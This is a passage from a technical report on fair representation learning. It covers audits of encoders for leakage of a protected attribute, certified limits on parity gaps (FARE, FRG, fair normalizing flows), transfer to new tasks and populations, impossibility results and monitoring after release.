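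Gitiaux and Rangwala also prove that better probes can't fully solve the problem. Suppose a deterministic encoder has K equally common outputs, and a separate coin toss for each output has decided in advance which group has it. Z then determines A completely, so some classifier has a gap of 1. But an auditor who has seen n people can't tell which group has an output that none of them had. The probability that a new person has such an output is (1 − 1/K)ⁿ. With 10,000 outputs and 1,000 people this is 0.90, so on average no auditor can find a gap above 0.10. With ten outputs, 1,000 people are enough to reveal which group has each output.

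Real data are rarely so arbitrary, because people with similar data tend to have similar chances of belonging to a group. Audits of real encoders can therefore be informative. But nobody can use a finite sample to certify a deterministic encoder with a very large number of outputs without assuming something about the data.

### An audit of eight methods

Cerrato and colleagues audited eight methods on six datasets. The methods included LFR, an adversarial encoder, the variational fair autoencoder and Moyer and colleagues' encoder. The datasets were Adult, German credit, a bank's marketing records, the COMPAS criminal-justice records, and census data from Alaska and Hawaii. The team chose the two states because predicting race there took complex models, which suggested that race would be hard to remove.

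For each method and dataset, the researchers split the data at random 15 times, searched 100 settings for the one that best predicted the label, and retrained the encoder with 11 fairness weights from 0 to 1. They then passed each representation to an automated machine-learning program, which searched for the model that best predicted A, and tested that model on held-out people. This took about 225,000 model fits and 110,000 automated fits. The whole project took about a week on four computers without graphics processors, so a producer with a single encoder to check could feasibly run this kind of audit.

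The methods' decisions were about equally fair, and generally became fairer as the fairness weight increased. The representations differed much more in how well the program could recover A from them. For encoders with random or quantised outputs (rounded to a few levels), the program's success fell to about chance at high fairness weights. For deterministic encoders with full-precision outputs, it stayed well above chance at many or all weights. These encoders included the adversarial encoder and the AIF360 version of LFR, whose parity term compares only averages and so has the weakness described earlier. On COMPAS, the adversarial encoder had the best combination of accuracy and fair decisions of the eight methods, but the program could still recover A from its representation.

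Cerrato and colleagues suggest that the decisions may be fair because the final classifier is weak. When A and Y are correlated, a classifier that predicts Y badly also tends to treat the groups alike. A bank that trains a better classifier on the same representation could therefore bring back the gap between groups.

One of the quantised encoders used no random draws and also leaked little, so coarse outputs seem to help even without randomness. Randomness alone does not guarantee low leakage, as Moyer and colleagues showed when they probed a variational fair autoencoder. The comparison may also be slightly unfair to some methods, because the search for settings used a fairness weight of zero. Settings chosen for fairness might have leaked less.

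### When a network cannot lose information

Cerrato and colleagues offer a theorem to explain why deterministic encoders leak. Suppose every layer of the network is one-to-one, which means that it never gives two different inputs the same output. Then anyone who knows the network can work backwards from Z to X. No computation can add information about A, so Z can't hold more of it than X does, and X can't hold more than Z. Hence

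I(Z; A) = I(X; A)

and training has removed nothing. The best possible probe also does exactly as well on Z as on the original data, so the largest possible parity gap is unchanged.

The theorem assumes, among other things, that the activation function, which a layer applies to each of its numbers, is one-to-one. The sigmoid and tanh functions are, but the widely used ReLU isn't, because it turns every negative number into 0. Yet when Cerrato and colleagues tested a ReLU version of the adversarial encoder, it didn't remove the information consistently either, so the theorem can't be the whole explanation.

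The weights must also define a one-to-one mapping, and the paper overstates how easily this happens when it claims that different inputs always get different representations, even if Z has fewer dimensions than X. A layer that adds two features is a counterexample, since it turns both (1, 3) and (2, 2) into 4. For continuous data, any linear layer that reduces the number of dimensions must merge some inputs. The claim is more plausible for data with a limited number of possible records. Three yes-or-no answers fit into a single number without loss if the weights are 1, 2 and 4, because each of the eight combinations has a different sum. With weights of 1, 1 and 1, many combinations have the same sum. Most choices of weights keep a finite set of records apart, but training could in principle find weights that merge some of them.

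The theorem also assumes infinite precision. It treats 0.5000000001 and 0.5000000002 as different outputs, although a computer may round them to the same number and a probe may be unable to use the difference. As training moves the representations of different groups closer together, recovering A becomes harder in practice even if the mutual information stays the same. A bank is unlikely to find the necessary classifier by accident, but it might if it were trying to recover A.

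Finally, the encoder must not add randomness or receive A as an input. An encoder that receives A can shift one group's data until it overlaps with the other's, and nobody can then undo the shift without knowing A.

### Noise and binary outputs

Adding noise to Z makes an audit more reliable because it blurs the differences between individual outputs. Gitiaux and Rangwala add a random draw from a bell curve with standard deviation σ to each number in Z. The distribution of Z in each group is then a mixture of bell curves, one for each person, and the producer can estimate it by averaging the curves of the people in the sample. Their auditor guesses the group with the higher estimated density at each point, so it needs no training.

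They prove that the average difference between the auditor's gap and the largest possible gap is at most

2 exp(r² / 2σ²) · (1/√n₀ + 1/√n₁)

where r is the largest distance of any noise-free output from zero, and n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of people in each group. If r and σ are both 1 and each group has 10,000 people, this is 0.07. If σ is 0.5, it is 0.30. If σ is 0.25, it is over 100, which is useless because a gap can't exceed 1. On Adult, they measured the trade-off between accuracy and parity with σ at only 0.015, so the formula gives a useful limit there only if the outputs themselves were tiny.

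In the table above, noise reduced the auditor's error to 0.05 on the rolls and 0.06 on the shapes, but the later classifier's gap was still larger than the auditor's. The method therefore gives a much better estimate than an adversary, but it does not provide a certificate for the given sample. It also made the rolls much harder to reconstruct, with a reconstruction error of 1.19 compared with 0.09 and 0.02 for the adversarial encoders. On the shapes, all three reconstruction errors were 0.01.

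Cerrato, Köppel and colleagues (2022), in *Invariant Representations with Stochastically Quantized Neural Networks*, restrict each number in Z to 0 or 1 and draw it at random, with a probability that depends on the person's data. A representation with m such numbers has 2ᵐ possible values, so the producer can count how often each value occurs in each group and estimate I(Z; A) from the counts. This is practical with ten numbers, which have 1,024 combinations, but not with 30, which have more than a billion.

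To avoid counting combinations, they also propose adding up the information about A that each number in the representation holds on its own. They argue that this sum is never below the information in the whole representation, but their proof wrongly assumes that a certain quantity can't be negative. Suppose half of group 0 gets (0, 0) and the other half (1, 1), while half of group 1 gets (0, 1) and the other half (1, 0). Each number is 1 for half of each group, so on its own it reveals nothing about A, and the sum is zero. Together, the two numbers always reveal A, but a penalty on the sum would not detect this.

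Their experiments are consistent with this concern. When they trained random forests of 1,000 trees to recover A, the version that counts combinations best balanced hiding A with keeping information about the label. The simpler version's representation hid A comparatively badly on COMPAS but well on Adult and the bank data.

### Fair Normalizing Flows

Balunović and colleagues designed their encoder so that the producer can compute the best possible probe instead of searching for it. The encoder is a normalizing flow, a neural network made of reversible steps, so each output comes from exactly one input. If the producer knows how common each kind of record is in a group, a standard formula gives the distribution of that group's outputs. The best probe predicts the group in which the output z is more common. Ordinary networks don't allow this calculation because many inputs can lead to the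 same z.

The method uses a separate flow for each group and trains the flows to make their output distributions overlap. Cerrato and colleagues' theorem doesn't apply to it because, although each flow is one-to-one, someone who sees only z doesn't know which flow to reverse.

Suppose 50 per cent of group 0 rent their homes, 30 per cent own them and 20 per cent live with relatives, while in group 1 the figures are 30, 50 and 20 per cent. The encoder gives the most common category in each group the same code, and so on down the ranking. Renters in group 0 and owners in group 1 therefore share a code, and the codes have the same distribution in both groups. Balunović and colleagues prove that no other one-to-one recoding of the categories brings the groups closer together. But this matching can make predictions much less accurate if owners repay more often than renters, so they also offer a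 version that matches only people with the same predicted label.

On Adult, the calculated limit on any probe's accuracy was 61.12 per cent, and the trained probe reached 59.56 per cent. This is a large improvement on probes with 85 per cent accuracy, but the limit still allows a parity gap of 0.22. The encoder's label accuracy was 84.43 per cent, compared with about 86 per cent for the adversarial encoders.

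The guarantee also depends on how accurately the producer estimates how common each kind of record is. If the total variation distance between the estimate and the truth is below ε/2 in each group, the limit on the gap rises by at most ε. But ε is usually impossible to calculate for real data. Balunović and colleagues reply that no trained probe clearly exceeded the limit in their tests, which is reassuring but again evidence from probes that failed. They suggest that regulators set rules for making these estimates. The producer also has to know A for every new applicant to choose the right flow.

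### FARE: certificates from a tree with few leaves

*FARE* (Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues, 2023) removes the need for such estimates by restricting the encoder to a short list of outputs. The encoder is a decision tree, which sorts people by a series of questions, such as whether they are older than 24, and gives everyone in the same leaf the same Z. A classifier that uses Z can only decide which leaves to accept, so the producer can calculate an upper limit on the gap of every possible classifier by counting the members of each group in each leaf.

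The tree chooses its questions to minimise

(1 − γ) · G(Y) + γ · (0.5 − G(A))

where G is 2p(1 − p) and p is the share of people in a leaf who have Y = 1 or A = 1. G is 0 if everyone in the leaf is the same and 0.5 if they are evenly mixed. The tree therefore looks for leaves in which people have the same label but come from both groups, and γ determines how much the mixing counts.

The certificate starts from the balanced accuracy of the best possible probe, written as a sum over the leaves:

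b = Σᵢ pᵢ · max(qᵢ₀ / 2q₀, qᵢ₁ / 2q₁)

Here pᵢ is the share of all people who are in leaf i, qᵢ₀ and qᵢ₁ are the shares of people in that leaf who belong to groups 0 and 1, and q₀ and q₁ are the groups' shares of the population. In the earlier example with three values of Z, 36 per cent of applicants have the first value, and two-thirds of them belong to group 0. That value contributes 0.36 × 0.667 / 1.2 = 0.20 to b. The other two contribute 0.175 each, so b is again 0.55.

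The producer knows these shares only from a sample, so Jovanović and colleagues replace each one with a cautious estimate:

1. From the training data, calculate upper limits on 1/2q₀ and 1/2q₁ that both hold with 99.5 per cent confidence.
2. In validation data that played no part in building the tree, count the members of each group in each leaf. Calculate upper limits on qᵢ₀ and qᵢ₁, multiply them by the limits from step 1, and call the larger product tᵢ. These limits hold for all leaves at once with 96 per cent confidence.
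3. Average tᵢ over the n people in a separate test set and add a margin of (t_max − t_min) · √(−ln 0.005 / 2n). With 99.5 per cent confidence, the result S is at least as large as the true average.
4. The certified gap is 2S − 1.

The chances of error add up to at most 0.5 + 4 + 0.5 = 5 per cent, so the certificate holds with 95 per cent confidence. Steps 1 and 2 use Clopper–Pearson intervals, which are valid for samples of any size. The procedure does not depend on the shape of the data or the consumer's choice of classifier, but the samples must come from the population in which the consumer will use Z. The next section examines this condition.

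The tree needs few leaves because of step 2. Suppose the groups are equally large and the tree has three leaves, each an even mixture of the two groups. The true limit on the gap is then zero. With 1,000 validation people in each leaf, tᵢ is about 0.54 and the certified gap is about 0.08, ignoring the margins from the other steps. With 100 in each leaf, the certified gap is about 0.25.

Jovanović and colleagues varied the maximum number of leaves under three settings, which also differed in the minimum size of a leaf and the amount of validation data:

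| Fairness weight γ | Maximum leaves | Accuracy | Measured gap | Certified gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 3 | 73.5% | 0.001 | 0.028 |
| 0.999 | 50 | 77.7% | 0.004 | 0.082 |
| 0.85 | 3 | 78.6% | 0.029 | 0.067 |
| 0.85 | 50 | 80.5% | 0.049 | 0.191 |
| 0.3 | 3 | 78.6% | 0.081 | 0.138 |
| 0.3 | 50 | 81.2% | 0.058 | 0.303 |

A regulator who caps the certified gap at 0.10 would have to accept an accuracy of about 79 per cent instead of 81. In the last two rows, the measured gap falls even though the certified gap more than doubles. This can happen because the measured gap comes from a classifier trained to predict the label, while the certified gap must cover the worst use of all 50 leaves and the uncertainty about each one.

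They also checked a certificate on US health data, with age as A. On one representation, the original classifier had an accuracy of 79.3 per cent and a measured gap of 26.2 percentage points, and the certified gap was 39.1. They trained 24 more classifiers of various kinds on that representation, half of them to be as unfair as possible, and none had a gap above the certified one. Some trained only for accuracy had larger gaps than the original classifier. The certificate was correct, but a regulator would be unlikely to approve a representation that might allow a gap of 39 points.

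The method's other drawbacks are modest. On census income data, the most accurate trees were at most 1.5 percentage points less accurate than a classifier trained on the original data. Fitting a tree took three seconds, compared with 19 minutes to an hour for four neural encoders. Anyone can also see what a leaf means. With more than two groups, the producer repeats the procedure for each pair and lowers the permitted chance of error each time.

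The counting steps should work for any encoder with few possible outputs. Jovanović and colleagues tried ordinary clustering, which produced valid certificates but much larger gaps because it ignored fairness. They excluded LFR because it assigns people to prototypes at random. But the counts require only independent samples of Z and A, so a producer who releases one randomly drawn prototype per person could use the same procedure.

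### Choosing the limit in advance

FARE calculates a certificate for a finished tree, so a producer who needs a gap below 0.08 has to keep trying settings. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* proposes FRG, in which the producer sets the limit and the confidence level first. FRG trains a neural encoder on most of the data, then trains a separate adversary to recover A. It measures the adversary's gap on people it has held back and calculates an upper confidence bound. If the bound is below the producer's limit, FRG releases the encoder. Otherwise it reports that it found no solution. It doesn't test more encoders on the same people, because eventually one would pass by luck.

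In experiments with 20 training sets for each setting and a permitted failure rate of 10 per cent, FRG found a solution and stayed within the limit, each at least 90 per cent of the time. Most rival methods that met the limit on validation data often exceeded it on new test data. FARE was also reliable, but its certified gaps were often several times the limit, and FRG tended to predict better when the limit was strict.

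FRG's confidence limit covers sampling error but not the possibility that a better adversary exists, because the proof assumes the best possible adversary and in practice FRG trains an approximate one. FRG is therefore a careful audit with a probe rather than a certificate in FARE's sense. FARE's looser but unconditional limit is the better choice for a producer who expects a hostile data consumer, while FRG's accuracy may be more useful to one who mainly worries about careless consumers.

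### Leakage and actual decisions

A limit that applies to every possible classifier can be a poor predictor of what one particular system does. Vassøy and colleagues studied this with recommender systems, which rank items such as films for each user. They used data from about 6,000 users of the film site MovieLens, with gender and age as A, and many artificial datasets. For each system, they compared how well a probe could recover A from the representation and from the list of 40 recommendations.

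On MovieLens, the AUC for the recommendations approached 0.5 while the AUC for the representation was still about 0.6. Reducing the representation's leakage further would probably make the recommendations worse without making them more equal. Systems with the same leakage also differed in how much their recommendations depended on A. On artificial data with small differences between groups, one fair method matched another's recommendations even though the AUC for its representation was 0.04 higher. On MovieLens, the comparison was reversed. Ranking the two methods by leakage would therefore have been misleading on both datasets.

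These results have a weakness too, because an AUC of 0.5 for the recommendations also means only that a probe failed to recover group membership. The neural network that Vassøy and colleagues trained on the lists missed small differences that were detected by a simple measure of how popular the recommended items were with the smaller group. On the artificial data with small differences, that measure never came close to 0.5. There may also be differences below the first 40 items in the rankings.

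Someone who both builds the representation and makes the decisions has little reason to judge fairness by leakage, since they can measure the parity gap in their decisions directly. A data producer who releases Z to others can't measure that gap, so they need a limit on it that holds for any model the recipients might train.

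## Using a representation for new tasks and new populations

Recipients of a representation may use it for tasks its producer never considered, and on applicants unlike the people in the producer's data. Zemel and colleagues expected it to work in these cases, writing in 2013 that it could "turn any classification algorithm into a fair classifier", though their only transfer test was to predict age from a representation trained on income. Researchers have since tested representations on many more tasks, and proved that no useful representation can guarantee parity in every population.

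### How a representation can shrink to one bit

Producers often train an encoder with the label of one task, the proxy task, and then report accuracy and the parity gap on that same task. Pouget, Jovanović and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Drawing Board for Fair Representation Learning*, argue that this practice favors representations that are useless for any other task.

Suppose a classifier trained on Z predicts loan repayment with 80 per cent accuracy and a parity gap of 0.05. Instead of Z, the producer could release only this classifier's yes-or-no prediction for each person. A bank that copies the prediction gets the same accuracy and the same gap, so a test on the loan task can't distinguish the two representations. The single bit looks safer, because only four classifiers can use it (accept everyone, accept nobody, copy the prediction or reverse it) and none of them has a gap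 above 0.05. But an insurer who wants to predict claims would have only the loan prediction to work with.

If the producer tailors a representation so closely to one task that it is useless for others, the producer has trained a fair classifier for that task and had no need of a representation. Producers who want tight certificates also have a reason to narrow the representation, because certificates are tightest when the encoder has few possible outputs.

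### The TransFair benchmark

Pouget and colleagues built TransFair, a benchmark that evaluates encoders mainly on transfer tasks. They looked for tasks on which an unconstrained classifier, trained on the original data without regard to fairness, has a parity gap between 0.05 and 0.5. The classifier's accuracy should be between 70 and 90 per cent, and more than five points better than always guessing the more common label. At least one transfer task in each dataset also had to be roughly unrelated to the proxy task. They measured this by agreement, the share of people with the same label on both tasks.

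The census data cover 183,896 working Californians in 2014, with sex as A. The hospital data consist of 218,415 patient records, with age above or below 60 as A.

| Data | Task | Agreement with proxy | Unconstrained gap | Unconstrained accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census | Income above $50,000 (proxy) | 100% | 0.065 | 80.0% |
| Census | Earnings | 86.3% | 0.066 | 84.2% |
| Census | Income above $30,000 | 81.0% | 0.055 | 80.1% |
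| Census | Commuting time | 59.3% | 0.066 | 72.7% |
| Census | Weeks worked | 54.5% | 0.054 | 82.1% |
| Hospital | Any serious other illness (proxy) | 100% | 0.358 | 75.1% |
| Hospital | Metabolic conditions | 70.3% | 0.394 | 78.4% |
| Hospital | Neurological conditions | 63.3% | 0.242 | 81.4% |
| Hospital | Joint conditions | 61.9% | 0.174 | 79.4% |
| Hospital | Miscellaneous conditions | 50.0% | 0.201 | 78.4% |

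Pouget and colleagues treat 50 per cent agreement as a sign that two tasks are independent, but independent labels agree exactly half the time only if at least one of them is evenly split. If two independent labels are each 1 for 30 per cent of people, they agree for 0.09 + 0.49 = 58 per cent of people. The agreement column is therefore a rough guide to how closely the tasks are related.

Pouget and colleagues tested five methods, three of which have already appeared: FARE, Fair Normalizing Flows and Moyer and colleagues' encoder. Of the other two, FCRL limits the information about A in Z, and sIPM-LFR compares the groups' average values for each function in a family of functions of Z and penalises the largest difference. They trained every encoder with the proxy label as its only target label. For each task, they then trained a small neural network on Z five times and recorded the average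 accuracy and the largest gap across the five runs.

All five methods did reasonably well on tasks closely related to the proxy, such as earnings, but much worse on weakly related tasks, such as weeks worked and the miscellaneous conditions. FARE seemed best overall on the labels used in training, but sIPM-LFR matched or slightly beat it on some others, including commuting time. FARE achieved a reasonable trade-off on every weakly related task when it trained on that task's own label, so those tasks were not simply too hard.

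On some hospital tasks, classifiers that used a supposedly fair representation had larger parity gaps than the unconstrained classifier. This doesn't contradict the theorem about independence, because these encoders achieve independence only approximately. Suppose an encoder cuts the gap on the proxy task from 0.358 to 0.25. Some classifier on Z then has a gap of at least 0.25, which is larger than the unconstrained gap of 0.174 for joint conditions. If Z has lost most of the information about joints but kept some about age, a classifier for joint conditions may well rely on age. A producer with a certificate for the same population, such as FARE's, would at least know how large the gap could be.

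### Does reconstruction help?

An obvious remedy is to train the encoder with a reconstruction loss instead of a proxy label. Pouget and colleagues retrained sIPM-LFR and the encoder from Moyer and colleagues this way. They also wrote a version of FARE whose tree groups people with similar data rather than people with the same label.

The new FARE did significantly better on weakly related tasks and worse on closely related ones. The other two methods improved slightly on some tasks, such as weeks worked, but still failed on the miscellaneous conditions. Pouget and colleagues suggest combining both losses might work better, but each encoder in this comparison used only one.

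Reconstruction can also leave FARE without its certificate. A tree that describes people in detail needs many leaves, and the search for good settings included trees with up to 12,800. Above about 200 leaves, FARE generally can't compute its limit on the parity gap. A producer who doesn't know the later tasks therefore has to choose between a detailed representation and one with a proven limit.

The benchmark covers only two datasets, and its consumers all use the same small network, so the results may not hold for stronger classifiers.

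A prediction task can also change when only its cut-off moves. In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) rebuilt the 1994 Adult data with people's actual incomes so they could move the $50,000 cut-off. That cut-off was at the 76th percentile of incomes overall, but at the 88th for Black people and the 89th for women. When they moved it to around $25,000, LFR and two other methods lost significantly more accuracy in reaching parity. More than 300 papers on fairness had used Adult by then, so much of the early evidence about fair representations concerns one unusual task.

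### Why no representation guarantees parity everywhere

Even a producer who has solved the problem of new tasks can't guarantee parity for every population. Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues (2021), in *Impossibility results for fair representations*, prove this in a few steps:

1. If Z can take at least two values, some classifier accepts people with one value and rejects people with another.
2. There must then be someone in one group whom this classifier accepts and someone in the other whom it rejects. If it treats everyone within each group alike, it accepts one whole group and rejects the other. If it divides one of the groups, take anyone from the other group, and the divided group contains somebody who gets the opposite decision.
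3. Imagine a population in which half the people are like the accepted person and half are like the rejected one. The acceptance rates are 100 per cent and zero, so the parity gap is 1.

The proof doesn't depend on how the producer trained the encoder, so better training can't remove this limitation. Only a representation that gives everyone the same value is safe in every population.

The population in step 3 is unrealistic, but ordinary changes in who applies can also break parity. Suppose an encoder gives each applicant code 1 or code 2, and the bank accepts everyone with code 1. If 240 of the 600 applicants from group 0 and 160 of the 400 from group 1 have code 1, both groups have an acceptance rate of 40 per cent. The bank then advertises on a university campus, and 240 students from group 1 apply, all with code 2. Group 1 now has 640 applicants, of whom 160 have code 1, so its acceptance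 rate falls to 25 per cent. The parity gap has grown from zero to 0.15, although neither the encoder nor the bank's rule has changed.

Parity here depends on the mix of people within group 1. If the group had shrunk from 400 applicants to 200, with code 1 still at 40 per cent, parity would have survived. The ratio of group sizes alone has no effect, because parity compares acceptance rates within each group. Lechner and colleagues define parity this way too, but they blur the point when they describe a bank branch with 80 applicants from one group and 37 from the other, and suggest that parity depends on that ratio.

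When a group's distribution of Z changes, no classifier's acceptance rate in that group can change by more than the total variation distance between the old and new distributions. The parity gap can therefore rise by at most the sum of the two groups' distances. In the example, group 0's distribution doesn't change and group 1's moves by 0.15, which is also how much the gap rises. A producer with a certified gap of 0.05 could still promise a consumer a gap of at most 0.10 if neither group's distribution moved by more than 0.025.

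Lechner and colleagues concede that parity is attainable when the population is fixed and the producer has data from it. They think this is rare, since university applicants differ between programmes and years, and loan applicants differ between branches and loan sizes. In *Fair Representation*, written at about the same time, Shen, Wong and Kankanhalli (2021) study the case where the population does not change. The total variation distance between the groups then limits the parity gap on every task, so a producer can guarantee a limit on the gap for unknown tasks, but only for a known population.

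### Equalised odds for more than one task

The producer has difficulty with equalised odds even when the population is known. Lechner and colleagues consider two tasks for the same people, such as predicting who will repay a loan and who will avoid an insurance claim. They prove that if the base rate for at least one task differs between groups, no representation can allow perfect predictions on both tasks and also guarantee that every classifier satisfies equalised odds on both.

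The reason is that if Z allows perfect predictions of both labels, a bank can misuse the insurance label as its prediction of repayment. For equalised odds to hold, the share of people who avoid a claim must be the same in both groups among those who repay, and again among those who default. An insurer can misuse the repayment label in the same way, so the share who repay must be the same in both groups among those who avoid a claim, and among those who don't. Together, these conditions force the four combinations of labels to occur in the same proportions in each group. The base rates are then equal on both tasks, which contradicts the assumption. (The printed theorem overlooks one exception. If the second label is the exact opposite of the first, releasing the first label serves both tasks.)

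Requiring parity as well makes matters worse. If Z satisfies class-conditional alignment, its distribution in group a is a mixture:

P(Z | A = a) = π_a · P(Z | Y = 1) + (1 − π_a) · P(Z | Y = 0)

where π_a is the group's base rate. When the base rates differ, the two groups' mixtures can be equal only if P(Z | Y = 1) and P(Z | Y = 0) are the same. Z then carries no information about Y, as Matsui Smola and Smola conclude.

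All of these are results about exact fairness. Shen and colleagues ask what happens when a producer comes close. They write α for the total variation distance between the groups' distributions of Z, and β for 1 minus the distance between the distributions of Z for Y = 1 and Y = 0. If Z predicts the label perfectly, β is 0, and if Z is useless for the task, β is 1. They consider seven measures of unfairness, covering parity, equalised odds and calibration, and prove that each is at most

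C · max(α, β)

where C depends on the measure, the base rates and the sizes of the groups. A representation that nearly hides A and predicts the label well is therefore approximately fair in several ways at once, although α and β can't both be zero when base rates differ.

They accept that Z may produce very unequal error rates on tasks it predicts badly, but argue that nobody is likely to deploy such inaccurate predictions. I doubt this, because a lender or an advertiser can profit from a predictor only slightly better than guessing. The producer also can't calculate β for a task without that task's labels, so for unknown tasks the producer can promise in advance only a limit on the parity gap.

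### Changes between places and years

Whether these theorems matter in practice depends on how much real populations change. Ding and colleagues assembled US census data for five prediction tasks, covering every state and the years 2014 to 2018. In most of their experiments, the task was to predict whether a person's income was above $50,000, and A indicated whether the person was Black or white.

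One experiment trained a classifier in one state, set a separate threshold for each group so that parity held there, and tested it in the other 49. Accuracy and the parity gap varied substantially between states, and parity often failed. The experiment adjusted thresholds instead of using a representation, but parity failed because the mix of people within each group differed between states, and that would affect a representation too.

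Differences between years mattered much less. Classifiers trained on national data from 2014 became slightly less accurate by 2018, while their parity gaps hardly changed. The same was true of a classifier that used LFR, but LFR had done little to improve parity in the first place. In a national comparison, it reduced the gap only from 17.7 to 16.6 percentage points, and accuracy fell from 81.7 to 78.7 per cent. There was also no recession in those four years, so the result is little evidence that the classifiers would hold up under a sudden change in the economy.

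### When base rates change

A recession might make members of one group less likely to repay, while the people who do repay still look much as they did before. Asiaee and Aryan (2026), in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, study this kind of change. They assume that the distribution of X stays the same among people with the same group and label, and only the base rates move. A group's acceptance rate is

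acceptance rate = π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR

where π is its base rate, and TPR and FPR are its true-positive and false-positive rates. The last two don't change, so a classifier that satisfied equalised odds continues to do so. The acceptance rate does change, because it depends on π.

For example, suppose a bank's true-positive and false-positive rates are 0.70 and 0.10 in group 0, and 0.75 and 0.25 in group 1. With the base rates of the running example, both acceptance rates are 40 per cent:

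| What happens | Base rates | Acceptance rates | Parity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0.50 and 0.30 | 0.40 and 0.40 | 0 |
| Group 1 falls by 0.10 | 0.50 and 0.20 | 0.40 and 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Group 1 falls and group 0 rises by 0.10 | 0.60 and 0.20 | 0.46 and 0.35 | 0.11 |
| Both fall by 0.10 | 0.40 and 0.20 | 0.34 and 0.35 | 0.01 |
| Group 0 falls by 0.10, group 1 by 0.12 | 0.40 and 0.18 | 0.34 and 0.34 | 0 |

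Asiaee and Aryan prove that, unless a classifier is useless, it keeps parity after a change in base rates only when the changes in the two base rates exactly offset each other, as in the last row. Since that would be a coincidence, they conclude that nobody should expect parity to carry over to a population with different base rates. But the fourth row shows that the loss of parity can be small when the change affects both groups alike. This may partly explain why parity gaps were so stable in the census data from 2014 to 2018.

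In their simulations, the parity gap rose from near zero to over 0.2 as the base rates moved, while the gap in error rates stayed at about 0.03. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* changed the base rates of test data and found similar behaviour in representations with marginal alignment. The changes in both studies were artificial, so the assumption about X held by design. In a real recession, people with excellent records may start to default, and then equalised odds can fail as well. Lechner and colleagues prove that no representation can guarantee equalised odds under every possible change either.

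### When a changed population is the reason to use a fair representation

So far, this report has treated a change of population as a threat. Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* that such a change is the only reason to use a fair representation for anyone who mainly wants accuracy. A hospital, for example, wants correct diagnoses for every group of patients, whether or not the groups get positive diagnoses at the same rate.

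Some features reflect the disease, and others reveal group membership. Data are biased, in the sense used here, if the group features help to predict the label even when the disease features are known. If the training data are unbiased, a well-trained ordinary model already ignores the group features, so a fair representation removes nothing the model would have used. If the training data are biased and later patients' data have the same bias, the removed features would have helped to predict the label, so accuracy falls. A fair representation can therefore improve accuracy only if the training data contain a bias that later patients' data don't.

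Jones and colleagues tested this with 660 training runs on chest X-rays, skin photographs and images of the retina. They biased one group's training data by removing some patients, corrupting images or changing labels, then tested on unaltered data. An adversarial encoder did better than ordinary training only when the bias was in the images and group membership was easy to predict from them. In those cases, it helped the group with the corrupted images without harming the other. When group membership was hard to predict, the encoder made diagnoses substantially less accurate for both groups, perhaps because it could hide A only by damaging features that also reflected the disease.

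These experiments measured accuracy in each group, not the parity gap, so they are evidence against using a fair representation as a general fix for biased data, but not against seeking parity for its own sake. The conditions for success are also hard to verify, because testing them requires unbiased data, and a hospital that had such data could simply train on them.

### What to monitor after release

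The most useful quantity to monitor is the distribution of Z within each group of each consumer's actual applicants. This requires knowing A for at least a sample of applicants, but it doesn't require labels. In the campus example, the producer would see the share of group 1 with code 1 fall from 40 to 25 per cent as soon as the students applied, long before anyone could default. If the encoder has few possible outputs, the producer can recalculate a certificate from the new counts. Otherwise it has to repeat the audit with new probes.

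The producer should compare the groups' acceptance rates separately for each consumer and, if possible, each branch. Suppose one branch accepts 50 per cent of group 0 and 30 per cent of group 1, while another branch of the same size accepts 30 per cent of group 0 and 50 per cent of group 1. If each branch has equally many applicants from both groups, the combined acceptance rate is 40 per cent for each group, which does not show the gap of 0.20 at each branch.

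The regulator can also require consumers to report their decisions, so that someone who holds A can calculate the actual parity gap. Reporting matters most when a consumer starts a new task. The consumer should give the producer a sample of labels, so the producer can compare a classifier trained on Z with an unconstrained one trained on X. If the classifier trained on Z has the larger gap, or is barely more accurate than always guessing the more common label, the representation is unsuitable for that task. The TransFair results suggest that an encoder trained on the new label would often do better.

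Labels usually arrive late, but the producer and consumer can estimate changes in base rates without them. Suppose the acceptance rate in group 1 falls from 0.40 to 0.35, and its true-positive and false-positive rates were 0.75 and 0.25. Solving Asiaee and Aryan's equation for the base rate gives (0.35 − 0.25) / (0.75 − 0.25) = 0.20. More refined versions of this estimate worked well in their tests with 500 or more unlabelled people per group. The estimate is wrong if the error rates have changed too, so someone should check it against the labels when they arrive.

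### Resetting thresholds or retraining

If the parity gap has grown on one task, the quickest repair is to choose new thresholds for each group. In one of Asiaee and Aryan's simulations, the gap after a change in base rates was 0.106. Choosing thresholds that equalised acceptance rates among the new applicants reduced it to 0.023, and also correcting the scores for the new base rates reduced it to 0.020. The repair lowered accuracy by about two points and raised the gap in error rates from 0.029 to about 0.15.

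A bank that sees only the representation Z can't apply different thresholds to different groups, because it doesn't know which group each applicant belongs to. Giving the bank the group attribute A would abandon the division of roles that made the representation attractive, and the law may forbid separate thresholds anyway. The producer then has to retrain the encoder.

A contract should say in advance when the representation will be retrained, for instance when the producer can no longer show with 95 per cent confidence that the parity gap is below the agreed limit. If checks are frequent, each needs a stricter confidence level, or some will raise false alarms by chance. Monitoring accuracy can't replace these checks, since in Ding and colleagues' data accuracy declined over time while the gap stayed the same. After retraining, code 1 may describe different people, so the producer has to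 encode old records again and every consumer has to retrain its classifiers.

If populations differ by region, it may be better to train several encoders from the start. Ding and colleagues found that training LFR separately in each state, rather than once nationally, reduced the combined gap from 16.6 to 14.0 percentage points and raised accuracy from 78.7 to 79.4 per cent.

When the groups' shares of the population have changed, the producer also has to decide how much weight to give each group in the old training data. *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness* (2026), which uses "representation" to mean how well the data represent each group, recommends a compromise between the old shares and the new ones. In a simulation where one group made up 10 per cent of the training data and 50 per cent of the later population, weighting it as 30 per cent worked best. Full correction to 50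 per cent reduces bias but relies heavily on a few people from the smaller group. The benefit of the compromise was small, with an average prediction error of 0.542 compared with 0.556 for full correction and 0.551 for no correction. Collecting new data from the smaller group is therefore probably a better use of effort than fine-tuning the weights.

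## What parity costs when base rates differ

If the groups' base rates differ, even a bank that knew exactly who would repay would have to make mistakes to satisfy demographic parity. In *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, Zhao and Gordon (2019) proved a lower limit on those mistakes for every encoder and classifier. They treat the recorded labels as true, an assumption discussed in "What parity costs or repairs when labels are worse for one group".

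### The lower limit on errors

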